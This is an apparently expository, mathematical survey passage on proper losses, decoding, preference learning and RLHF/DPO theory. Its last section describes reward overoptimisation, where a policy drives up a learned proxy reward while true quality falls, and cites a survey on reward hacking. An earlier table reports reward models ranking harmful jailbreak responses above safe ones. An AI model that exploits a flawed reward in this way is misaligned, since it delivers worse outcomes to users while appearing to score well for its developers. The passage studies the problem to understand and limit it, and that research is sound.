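The Brier score, half the squared distance between $p$ and the one-hot vector of the label, is strictly proper too. Its excess risk is $\tfrac12\|q-p\|_2^2$.

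### From log loss to any bounded task loss

Suppose that the developer uses the forecast to choose an output $z$, and that the task loss $L(z,y)$ lies between 0 and $L_{\max}$. Let $z_p$ be the best output according to the forecast and $z_q$ the best one in truth. The cost of relying on the forecast is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L(z_p,Y)] - \mathbb{E}_q[L(z_q,Y)] \;\le\; \sum_y (q_y - p_y)\big(L(z_p,y) - L(z_q,y)\big) \;\le\; L_{\max}\,\|q-p\|_1.$$

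The first step subtracts the same difference in expected loss computed under $p$, which cannot be positive because $z_p$ is the best choice under $p$. The second holds because no difference between two losses exceeds $L_{\max}$. Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, carry out these steps for the right-or-wrong loss, and they work in the same way for any bounded loss. Pinsker's inequality, $\|q-p\|_1 \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}$, then gives

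$$\text{task excess} \;\le\; L_{\max}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

Because the square root is concave, the same bound holds for averages over inputs.

For $L_{\max} = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.1, a divergence of at most 0.005 nats is enough (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). The number of outputs does not appear in the bound, whereas the calibration function of the quadratic surrogate has a factor of $1/k$. The bound can be fairly tight. If a model predicts 0.38, 0.20 and 0.42 for the film, it picks three stars instead of one, which raises the expected right-or-wrong loss by 0.10. The L1 error is 0.14, and the divergence of 0.0123 nats gives a bound of 0.157.

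The Brier score protects less well against bad decisions when there are many outputs. Suppose that customers of the earlier shop, with its million products in ten departments, buy from only one department and choose evenly among its 100,000 products. A model that spreads its forecast evenly over all million products gives every department the same probability, so a decision based on it may pick the wrong department every time. Its excess Brier score is only about $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, because the error is spread over so many products that the sum of its squares is small. Its excess log loss is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats.

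The same argument covers other uses of the forecast. Bao and Takatsu show that if a developer ranks two items by their predicted probability of being relevant, the expected ranking error exceeds the minimum by at most the sum of the two probability errors. They also treat labels with known error rates. If a fifth of yes/no labels flip at random, a developer can correct the predicted probabilities by dividing their distance from 0.5 by 0.6, but this also multiplies any error in them by about 1.67.

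### Where the difficulty goes

One forecast can thus work for every bounded task loss, including those for which no convex surrogate on item scores is consistent. But the model must learn the whole distribution, and the decoder must find the best decision.

For sequences, the divergence is a sum over positions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

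A total divergence of 0.005 nats allows an average of 0.00025 per label for 20 labels, and 0.000005 per token for a response of 1,000 tokens. The accuracy needed at each position therefore rises with the length of the output. A developer also can't check whether a model meets the target, because the measured log loss is the divergence plus the entropy of the data, and nobody knows the entropy of human text.

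Data requirements can also be exponential. Without any known structure, estimating a distribution over $k$ outcomes to an L1 error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $k/\varepsilon^2$ samples. For 20 yes/no labels and an error of 0.1, this is about 100 million samples for a single input. Many tasks need much less than the full distribution. For the Hamming loss, for example, the 20 separate label probabilities are enough.

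Finding the output with the lowest expected loss can be computationally hard even when the forecast is perfect, as it is for pairwise disagreement. If an approximate search finds an output whose expected loss under the forecast is within $\delta$ of the lowest, the bound on the task excess grows by only $\delta$.

### Argmax, sampling and minimum-Bayes-risk decoding

*On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (Trauger and Tewari, 2025) studies which decoders are consistent for language models. It assumes that the model's next-token probabilities converge to the true ones, so any remaining error comes from the decoder.

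Suppose a model forecasts the weather for three days. The true distribution, which the model has learned exactly, gives a 40% chance of three dry days, a 35% chance of three wet days and a 25% chance of a wet day, then a dry day, then a wet day.

| Decoder | Output | Chance that all three days are right | Expected number of wrong days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax over sequences | Dry, dry, dry | 40% | 1.55 |
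| Greedy, one day at a time | Wet, wet, wet | 35% | 1.45 |
| Lowest expected number of wrong days | Wet, dry, wet | 25% | 1.15 |
| Sampling | Any of the three | 34.5% | 1.415 |

Greedy decoding starts with "wet" because the first day is wet 60% of the time, so it misses the most likely sequence. Choosing the most likely weather for each day separately gives the fewest expected errors, but the result is the least likely of the three sequences.

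Sampling is the only one of these decoders whose outputs follow the true distribution, although it is not the best choice for either count of errors. Trauger and Tewari prove that sampling is consistent for every true distribution when the task loss is the log loss of the decoder's own output distribution. A deterministic decoder has infinite loss under this task loss unless the true distribution is deterministic, because it gives zero probability to sequences that occur. For loss functions that count wrong tokens, wrong runs of $N$ tokens or wrong sequences, a decoder is suboptimal if it has any chance of producing a suboptimal output.

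Even if the model is only approximately right, the probability of any event differs between $p$ and $q$ by at most half the L1 distance, so at a divergence of 0.005 nats, no probability differs by more than five percentage points. If 3% of human answers to a question contain a certain error, a model that imitates those answers perfectly also makes that error 3% of the time. The guarantee concerns the distribution of the training text, and RLHF deliberately moves the model away from that distribution.

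Many developers sample at a *temperature* below 1, which raises each next-token probability to a power above 1 and rescales. Trauger and Tewari show that any temperature other than 1 distorts the distribution unless it is uniform or deterministic. Lowering the temperature can even make the most likely sequence less likely. At temperature 0.5, the chance that the first day is wet rises from 60% to 69%, so the most likely sequence, dry, dry, dry, falls from 40% to 31%, while wet, wet, wet rises from 35% to 46%.

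Trauger and Tewari show that a decoder that can only query next-token probabilities can take exponential time to find the most likely sequence. If every token seems equally likely, the decoder has to check every possible beginning, because an unchecked one might lead to a likelier sequence. The search can be fast when the distribution has a known structure. In a Markov chain, for example, each token depends only on the one before, so dynamic programming can find the most likely sequence quickly.

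Practical decoders therefore use approximations. Trauger and Tewari tested one that finds the most likely next few tokens, keeps the first and repeats. On random Markov chains with eight possible tokens, it failed to find the output with the fewest expected wrong tokens about 10% of the time, even when sequences were short and a few transitions dominated. Looking further ahead can lead to a worse output. For any two lookahead lengths shorter than the full sequence, the shorter one finds the best output on some distributions where the longer one does not.

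*Minimum-Bayes-risk decoding* chooses the output with the lowest expected task loss under the model. The usual approach, which *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) describes, is to draw sequences from the model and pick the one that agrees best with the others on average. In *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain assumptions the gap to the optimum is at most on the order of $n^{-1/2}$ for $n$ reference samples, even though there are vastly more possible sequences than samples. Samples from the model can't correct the model's own errors, though, and *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* notes that few studies have examined the assumption that the model is a good substitute for the true distribution.

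### When the loss compares distributions

In the cases so far, the task loss applied to a decision. A developer may instead care about the distribution itself, for example to report what share of viewers would give each star rating. The possible outputs then form a continuum, so the finite-output theorems do not apply directly.

No loss on individual labels has the L1 distance $\|q-p\|_1$ as its excess risk, because an expected loss over labels is linear in $q$, and the L1 distance cannot be made linear by subtracting a term that depends on $q$ alone. The developer therefore has to minimise a different objective and use it to bound the L1 distance.

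Bao and Takatsu prove that strict properness is exactly what this requires. They consider losses that are infinite only when a label occurs to which the model gave zero probability. For these losses, the distance between $p$ and $q$ is certain to vanish along with the surrogate excess if and only if the loss is strictly proper. Let $f(q)$ be minus the lowest expected loss attainable at $q$, which is a convex function, and define its *modulus of convexity* as

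$$\omega(r) = \inf_{\|q-p\| \ge r}\left[\frac{f(q)+f(p)}{2} - f\Big(\frac{q+p}{2}\Big)\right].$$

Their bound is $\omega(\|q-p\|) \le \tfrac12 R$, where $R$ is the surrogate excess. With two labels and the log loss, $\omega(r)$ is at least $r^2/8$, so the L1 distance is at most $2\sqrt{R}$. Pinsker's inequality gives $\sqrt{2R}$, so the general method's bound is looser by a factor of about 1.4 in this case.

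They also show that, for a broad class of strictly proper losses, no bound of this kind can shrink faster than the square root of the surrogate excess. The surrogate excess is the gap between $f$ and its tangent. Although a convex function can have kinks, at most points this gap grows no faster than the square of the distance from the point of tangency. This lower limit does not contradict the linear bound of Cao and colleagues, which limits the loss from a decision rather than the error in the probabilities.

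Loss embeddings extend to continuous outputs. Ciliberto and colleagues allow the vectors $\psi(z)$ and $\varphi(y)$ to have infinitely many coordinates. They prove that an embedding exists whenever there are finitely many labels, the outputs form a compact set and the loss is continuous in the output. This covers the Brier score, and the log loss if every predicted probability must exceed some positive minimum. If $c$ bounds the length of $\psi(z)$ and the label vectors have length at most 1, the task excess is at most $2c\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is now the least-squares excess. For the Brier score with $k$ labels, their general estimate of $c$ is $\sqrt{k-1}$, about 1,000 for a million labels.

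The decoder never has to compute the embedding. It outputs

$$\hat z(x) = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i(x)\,L(z, y_i),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i(x)$ come from regression on the inputs and measure how relevant training example $i$ is to $x$. Under a regularity assumption on the data, the task excess falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many examples.

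This approach is most useful when the labels are themselves distributions, such as histograms of ratings. A natural loss is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total work needed to turn one histogram into the other by moving probability. If all the ratings are three stars, it penalizes a forecast of one star more than a forecast of two, while the L1 distance penalizes both equally. It is slow to compute, so practitioners often use the Sinkhorn approximation, which adds an entropy term to the minimization. *Differential Properties of Sinkhorn Approximation for Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (Luise, Rudi and colleagues, 2018) proves that this approximation is infinitely differentiable wherever all probabilities are positive, and uses this smoothness to show that a decoder of the above form is consistent for the Sinkhorn loss.

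The best forecast still depends on the loss. Suppose half of the observed histograms put all their weight on 0 and the other half put it on 20. If the loss for moving probability is the squared distance moved, the best single forecast puts everything on 10, with an average loss of 100. The log loss is minimised by the average histogram, half on 0 and half on 20, which has an average squared-distance loss of 200. If the numbers are ratings from people who love or hate a film, the squared-distance optimum seems wrong because it predicts that everyone is indifferent.

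### Properties that no loss can target

A developer may want only a summary of the distribution, such as its mean or spread. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) calls a summary *elicitable* if some loss has its lowest expected value only when the model reports that summary correctly. The mean is elicitable through squared error and the median through absolute error, and other quantiles are also elicitable.

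The variance is not elicitable. If some loss did elicit it, a report of 0 would minimise the expected loss both for a reward that is always 0 and for a reward that is always 1, because each has zero variance. A report of 0 would then also minimise the expected loss under a 50/50 mixture of the two, which is the average of their expected losses. But the mixture has a variance of 0.25. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives the general version, which mixes any two distributions with equal variances and different means.

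The variance is not elicitable on its own, but one can elicit the mean of $Y$ and the mean of $Y^2$ separately and subtract the square of the first from the second. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) defines the *elicitation complexity* of a summary as the number of such quantities needed to compute it, which is 2 for the variance. Conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases, is not elicitable on its own either, as Gneiting notes, although the quantile that marks the start of those cases is.

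A full predicted distribution avoids the problem in principle, since one can compute any summary from it. However, a small divergence does not guarantee an accurate variance. If the true reward is always 0 and the model gives a 1% chance to a reward of 100, the divergence is 0.01 nats, but the predicted variance is 99. The transfer bound does not help because squared deviations are unbounded unless the outcomes are bounded.

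### Omniprediction and restricted models

A restricted model class may not contain the true distribution. Minimising the log loss within the class can then lead to poor decisions, even if another model in the class would lead to good ones.

Suppose a model predicts the chance of a "yes" label as $\sigma(wx)$, with one parameter $w$. 90% of inputs have $x = 1$ and a 60% chance of "yes", and the rest have $x = -10$ and are always "yes". The log loss is lowest at $w \approx -0.19$, which gives predictions of 45% for $x = 1$ and 87% for $x = -10$. Thresholding at 50% then predicts "no" for $x = 1$. The total error is 54%, compared with 46% for any positive $w$.

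*Omniprediction* is a guarantee against this kind of failure. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced the idea of learning a single predictor that a user can adapt to many losses without going back to the data. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a family of losses and $\mathcal{C}$ a class of competing models. For each loss $\ell$, let $k_\ell(p)$ be the best action if the probability of "yes" is $p$. In the formal version of *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), a predictor $\tilde p$ is an $(\mathcal{L}, \mathcal{C}, \varepsilon)$-omnipredictor if

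$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, k_\ell(\tilde p(x)))\big] \;\le\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, c(x))\big] + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } \ell \in \mathcal{L}.$$

The true probabilities satisfy this with $\varepsilon = 0$ for every loss and every class. By the transfer bound, a forecast with an average divergence of $\varepsilon^2/2$ also satisfies it, up to an error of $\varepsilon$, for all losses between 0 and 1. An omnipredictor can be much further from the true probabilities, because it only has to match the best model in $\mathcal{C}$. It does not have to belong to $\mathcal{C}$.

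Gopalan and colleagues proved that efficient omnipredictors exist for convex losses, according to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025). Their method uses *multicalibration*, a stronger form of calibration. It requires the errors among inputs with the same prediction to average to about zero, even when weighted by the output of any model in $\mathcal{C}$. Learning such a predictor requires an algorithm that can find a model in $\mathcal{C}$ correlated with the labels whenever one exists.

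In the one-parameter example, ordinary calibration is enough. Replacing the prediction of 45% with the observed frequency of 60%, and 87% with 100%, puts both predictions above the threshold, so the decision is always "yes" and the error falls to 36%. The Pool Adjacent Violators algorithm makes this kind of correction by starting from the observed frequency at each prediction and merging neighbouring values until higher predictions never have lower frequencies. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that the result is an omnipredictor relative to all non-decreasing adjustments of the original prediction, so no other such adjustment does substantially better on any decision task.

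The original theory of omniprediction concerns yes/no labels, for which a single number describes the whole distribution. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) extends it to real-valued labels. Neither provides an efficient omnipredictor for a language model's distribution over all possible responses.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning* (DPL), in which the reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. The spread is meant to represent disagreement caused by hidden context rather than uncertainty from limited data, so it should remain even with unlimited comparisons.

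They tried two versions. One outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for a normal distribution. If an annotator prefers response $a$ to response $b$, the loss is

$$-\ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the log loss for the probability that a random score for $a$ exceeds an independent random score for $b$. The other version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores and computes the same probability by summing over pairs of scores. Neither version ever observes a score. The spread comes from the pattern of wins, since a response that annotators disagree about has win rates closer to 50%.

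In a synthetic test, simulated annotators agreed on the value of most options, but half valued the top fifth of options highly and the other half valued them at zero. DPL correctly gave these options a high variance.

In their main experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels as in their test of ordinary reward models. To detect hidden context, they computed $r^2$, the share of the total variance in scores due to differences between the responses' means. For the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the objectives lowered $r^2$ in both versions, but a single value is hard to interpret by itself, because the normal version scored 0.53 on the mixture and the categorical version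 scored 0.53 on the harmlessness labels alone.

They then ranked responses by the 1% quantile of their scores instead of the mean. This penalises responses that some annotators would strongly dislike, such as a helpful answer to a harmful request. The table shows how often each model, trained on the mixed labels, scored a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness:

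| Reward model | Ranks by | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from using the quantile. When responses were scored by the means of the predicted distributions, both DPL models preferred harmful responses more often than the ordinary reward model did. The improvement also reduced helpfulness by about two percentage points. These figures come from reward models scoring existing responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on those scores, so the experiment does not show how often one would give in to a jailbreak.

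### What comparisons cannot identify

A strictly proper loss recovers the distribution of whatever the training data record. DPL's loss is the log loss for comparisons, so at best it recovers the win rates. Inferring the score distributions behind those win rates requires further assumptions.

The spacing of the scores is one such assumption. The categorical loss depends only on which of two scores is higher, so stretching the gaps between the top scores doesn't change it. Stretching them does change the means, the variances and $r^2$, and can reverse the ranking of two responses by mean. The order of their 1% quantiles stays the same, which is another reason, besides the jailbreak results, to prefer quantiles.

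DPL also treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, although the same annotator judges both responses. Suppose half of annotators are strict and score $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0, while the other half are lenient and score them at 11 and 10. Every annotator prefers $a$. But if the scores were drawn independently from their true distributions, $a$ would win only 75% of the time, because a strict score for $a$ can be paired with a lenient score for $b$. The true distributions therefore fit the data badly, and training moves the model away from them. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the conditions under which DPL recovers the true distributions.

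Changing the model cannot overcome the limits of anonymous comparisons, and asking the same user repeatedly only partly overcomes them. If 70% of comparisons favour $a$, every user may have a 70% chance of choosing $a$, which under Bradley–Terry means a reward difference of 0.85. Alternatively, half of the users may choose $a$ 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, which means an average difference of 1.10. Asking each user twice distinguishes these two populations, because 49% of users choose $a$ both times in the first and 53% do in the second.

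But other pairs of populations remain indistinguishable. If $p$ is a user's chance of choosing $a$, then $d$ answers from each user determine only the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$ over the population. Two populations can have the same values for all of these averages but different average reward differences, because the reward difference is the log-odds of $p$, which is not a polynomial in $p$. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations in this way whose data are identical for $d$ repeated comparisons per user. Recruiting more users does not help distinguish them, because each new user also gives only $d$ answers.

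## When a policy is optimised against the learned reward

Consistency theorems compare two losses on one fixed distribution of data. Training a policy to maximise a learned reward changes that distribution, because the policy shifts towards high-scoring responses, including ones that were rare or absent in the annotators' comparisons. A reward model can therefore make almost no ranking errors on its training distribution and still lead to a bad policy.

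### From surrogate loss to policy regret

Fix a prompt, and let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[r^*(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r^*(y)].$$

Getting from a low training loss to low regret takes several steps, and consistency theory covers only the first row of this table:

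| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A small surrogate excess gives a small ranking error | The surrogate is calibrated for the ranking loss, the model class is rich enough, and the pairs come from the training distribution |
| A small ranking error gives good choices among a few samples | The samples come from the same distribution as the pairs, and the true reward is bounded |
| A small reward error gives an optimised policy with low regret | The error is small on the responses that the optimised policy produces |

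Choosing the better of two samples means ranking a pair, so it fails exactly as often as the reward model misorders pairs. Best-of-$N$ sampling involves $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. If the reward model misorders 0.02% of pairs, the chance of any misordered pair among 16 samples is at most 2.4%. With more than 100 samples, this bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

For a policy that can choose any response, the simplest guarantee requires a uniform error bound: $|\hat r(y) - r^*(y)| \le e$ for every response $y$. Let $\hat y$ have the highest learned reward and $y^*$ the highest true reward. Then

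$$r^*(y^*) - r^*(\hat y) = \underbrace{r^*(y^*) - \hat r(y^*)}_{\le\, e} + \underbrace{\hat r(y^*) - \hat r(\hat y)}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{\hat r(\hat y) - r^*(\hat y)}_{\le\, e} \;\le\; 2e.$$

**A uniform reward error of $e$ therefore reduces true reward by at most $2e$.** A small average error doesn't guarantee a small reduction. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's responses is bad but has the highest learned reward, and that the reward model orders all other responses correctly. The ranking error is at most about 0.02%, because only that share of random pairs contains a bad response. Even if the bad responses score 5 points above the rest, they add only about 0.001 to the average logistic loss. Best-of-$N$ sampling returns a bad response whenever it draws one, which happens 0.16% of the time with 16 samples, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000.

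An inequality in the work of Shi and colleagues on RLHF and DPO shows where the errors matter. If $\hat\pi$ maximises the learned reward exactly, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[r^*(y) - \hat r(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat\pi}[\hat r(y) - r^*(y)].$$

The regret comes from the reward model scoring the best policy's responses too low on average and the learned policy's responses too high. These errors are averaged over each policy's own responses, not over the training distribution. Shi and colleagues therefore propose judging a reward model by its squared error on reward differences between responses from the policy trained on it. A developer cannot measure this error before training that policy.

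### Coverage

A bound on average error becomes useful again if the policy cannot put too much weight on responses that the reference model rarely produces. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this weight with a *coverage coefficient*,

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

which is 1 for the reference model itself and grows as a policy concentrates on rarer responses. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error of the reward model on the reference model's responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

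$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,|\hat r(y) - r^*(y)| \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose the bad response has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 1, and every other reward is exact. Then $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$. For a policy with a coverage coefficient of 4, the average error is at most 0.02. A policy that always produces the bad response has a coefficient of 10,000, so the bound rises to 1, which is the actual error.

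The best policy's coefficient depends on the task. If 5% of the reference model's answers to a maths problem are correct, the reference distribution restricted to correct answers has a coefficient of 20. Huang and colleagues prove that no method using only samples, their probabilities and the learned reward can guarantee a regret below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ against a policy with coefficient $C$, for $C$ of at least 16. More computation cannot overcome this limit, because the reward model does not contain the missing information.

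For best-of-$N$ with rewards between 0 and 1, their upper bound on regret is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Drawing more samples raises the chance of including a good response, which shrinks the first term, but it also raises the chance of including a badly overrated one, which increases the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second term is 0.1 at $N = 100$ and 1 at $N = 10{,}000$. Even with the best $N$, regret can be on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, or about 0.046, compared with the ideal rate of $\varepsilon$. Best-of-$N$ reaches the ideal rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if no single response is much more likely under the best policy than under the reference. Tasks with right-or-wrong answers often meet this condition.

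Learning from data collected in advance requires similar conditions. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that competes with any target policy that the data cover. For coverage, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, require only that the mean squared reward error under the target policy be at most $C$ times the error on the data. If rewards are linear in known features, this condition can hold even for responses that annotators never compared, as long as the compared responses vary in the same features.

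### The right order is not enough

Perfect ranking accuracy is enough for best-of-$N$ sampling, but a KL-regularised policy also depends on the gaps between scores. With a uniform reference over two responses and $\beta = 1$, the policy gives the better response with probability 0.731 if the reward gap is 1 and 0.99995 if it is 10, although both reward models rank the responses correctly. If the true gap is 10 and the learned gap is 1, the policy gives the worse response 27% of the time and loses 2.7 points of true reward on average.

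Exaggerated gaps also do harm if the developer values staying close to the reference. Shi and colleagues show that the loss in KL-regularised value is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is now the best policy under the penalty. When the true gap is 1 and the learned gap is 10, the loss is 0.31, half of the 0.62 that the best policy achieves.

If $\hat r$ is an increasing function of $r^*$ on a given prompt, the KL-regularised policy shifts probability towards responses with higher true reward, so its average true reward on that prompt cannot fall below the reference model's at any $\beta$. The policy can therefore do worse than the reference model only if $\hat r$ misorders some responses, though these may be as rare as 1 in 10,000.

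### Two-stage and direct training

RLHF learns a reward first and then a policy, whereas DPO fits the policy directly to comparisons. Shi and colleagues compare the regularised value of the two methods' policies when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, data are unlimited and optimisation is exact:

| What the model classes contain | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Both methods find the best policy |
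| The true reward only | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| The best policy only | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Neither, but the classes match | Equal |
| Neither, and one class is larger | Either can be better |

The policy and reward classes match when every policy's log-probability ratios form a reward in the reward class and vice versa. A version of DPO that keeps drawing new pairs from the current policy can then beat both methods, because its comparisons reflect what the policy now produces. If only the reward class is adequate, drawing new pairs does not close the gap.

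Shi and colleagues think this last situation is more common than its opposite, because a good reward can be simpler than a good policy. In their example, the reward for the first of two tokens depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A policy must account for the second token when choosing the first, so its ideal parameters can depend on all $d$ features. Learning the reward then takes on the order of $k \ln d$ comparisons, while learning the policy takes on the order of $d$. For $k = 10$ and $d = 10{,}000$, that is about 92 against 10,000, before constants. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the learned reward model was also more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

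Agarwal and colleagues ask what direct methods can achieve without relying on the derivation of DPO. They point out that a low loss, or even a correct order for every pair, does not ensure good outputs, since a policy can give a good response 50.1% and a bad one 49.9%. Their benchmark is the policy whose log-probability ratios minimise the expected loss on every pair separately, if the class contains one. With the logistic loss, Bradley–Terry annotators and DPO's reference model, this is the best KL-regularised policy. They prove that a policy with surrogate excess $\epsilon$ has a KL divergence from the benchmark on the order of

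$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\epsilon}{c}},$$

where $C$ is the coverage constant and $c$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. A divergence of 0.01 nats means that no event's probability differs by more than about 7 percentage points, so for a bounded reward this also limits regret.

Consistency theory treats the logistic and squared losses alike, since both are calibrated, but they differ in curvature because the logistic loss flattens out as score differences grow. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise posts and had a Gemini model compare its summaries with those of the starting policy. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, it rose about as fast and stayed high. By the end of training, DPO's logistic loss had an average log-ratio difference of about 73 and an estimated curvature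 of 0.00066, compared with 4.7 and 2.0 for the squared loss.

Under the logistic loss, the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell towards zero, with the rejected ones falling faster. The loss kept improving while probability moved to responses that appeared in none of the comparisons. This is another form of RLHF's distribution shift, because DPO's training data contain no information about whether those responses are good.

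### Win rate as the target

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that preference data support only one kind of evaluation of a policy, its win rate. They impose two requirements. If the policy and its opponent each always give one fixed response, the evaluation must increase with the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response. And each comparison must count in proportion to how often the prompt, the policy's response and the opponent's response occur. They prove that every evaluation meeting both requirements has the form

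$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the opponent and $h$ is a strictly increasing function. Ranking accuracy on a fixed dataset fails the requirement about frequency, because the policy may never produce the responses in the dataset.

If Bradley–Terry holds, maximising reward is the special case in which $h$ is the log-odds. The choice of $h$ can change which of two imperfect policies ranks higher. Suppose one policy wins 70% of comparisons on every prompt, while another wins 95% on half of the prompts and 44% on the rest. The first has the higher average win rate (70% against 69.5%), but the second has the higher average log-odds (1.35 against 0.85).

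The best response also depends on the opponent. Among the three responses A, B and C from the section on reward models, B does best against an opponent that always gives C, and A does best against one that always gives B. Using a sampling distribution as the opponent gives the Borda count, and using an opponent that adapts gives NLHF. Win rate is therefore a different target for each opponent, and preference data do not determine which target the developer should want.

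DPO does not target any of them directly. Zhang and Ranganath prove that improving its objective need not improve the win rate, and they suggest selecting DPO checkpoints by measured win rate. But they also found that methods that optimise win rate directly did worse in practice than theory suggests. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of $h$ or regularisation did, so they recommend running these methods with several random seeds.

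### Reward overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* occurs when further increases in the learned reward lower the true reward. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) published the classic study. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and tracked the gold reward as policies trained on a learned proxy moved away from the starting model. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) adds that the decline was milder with larger reward models and more data.

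A short calculation explains both the rise and the fall. Let $\pi_t$ be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{t\hat r}$, where $t = 1/\beta$ measures the strength of optimisation. Differentiating the average true reward gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r^*, \hat r).$$

The true reward rises as long as it is positively correlated with the learned reward under the *current* policy. Near the start, the gain is proportional to $t$ and the KL divergence to $t^2$, so the gain grows as the square root of the KL divergence. The correlation on the training distribution determines only this initial behaviour.

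*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three responses whose true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference model gives them probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The learned reward is 0.6 times the true value plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If that score is 1 for the third response and 0 for the others, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. This reward model correctly orders 92% of random pairs of different responses, but optimisation gives:

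| $\beta$ | KL (nats) | Share of the third response | Learned reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 2% | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.495 | 0.794 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 9% | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 23% | 0.559 | 0.780 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 86% | 0.626 | 0.471 |

At first the policy mainly replaces the second response with the first, which is an improvement. Once the second response has almost disappeared, only the first and third remain, and the learned reward ranks them in the wrong order.

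Recent experiments show the same pattern outside Gao's original setting. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) rewarded medical answers according to a rubric, a list of criteria for each answer to meet. The score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports overoptimisation in DPO and in selection among samples, sometimes before training has completed one pass through the data.

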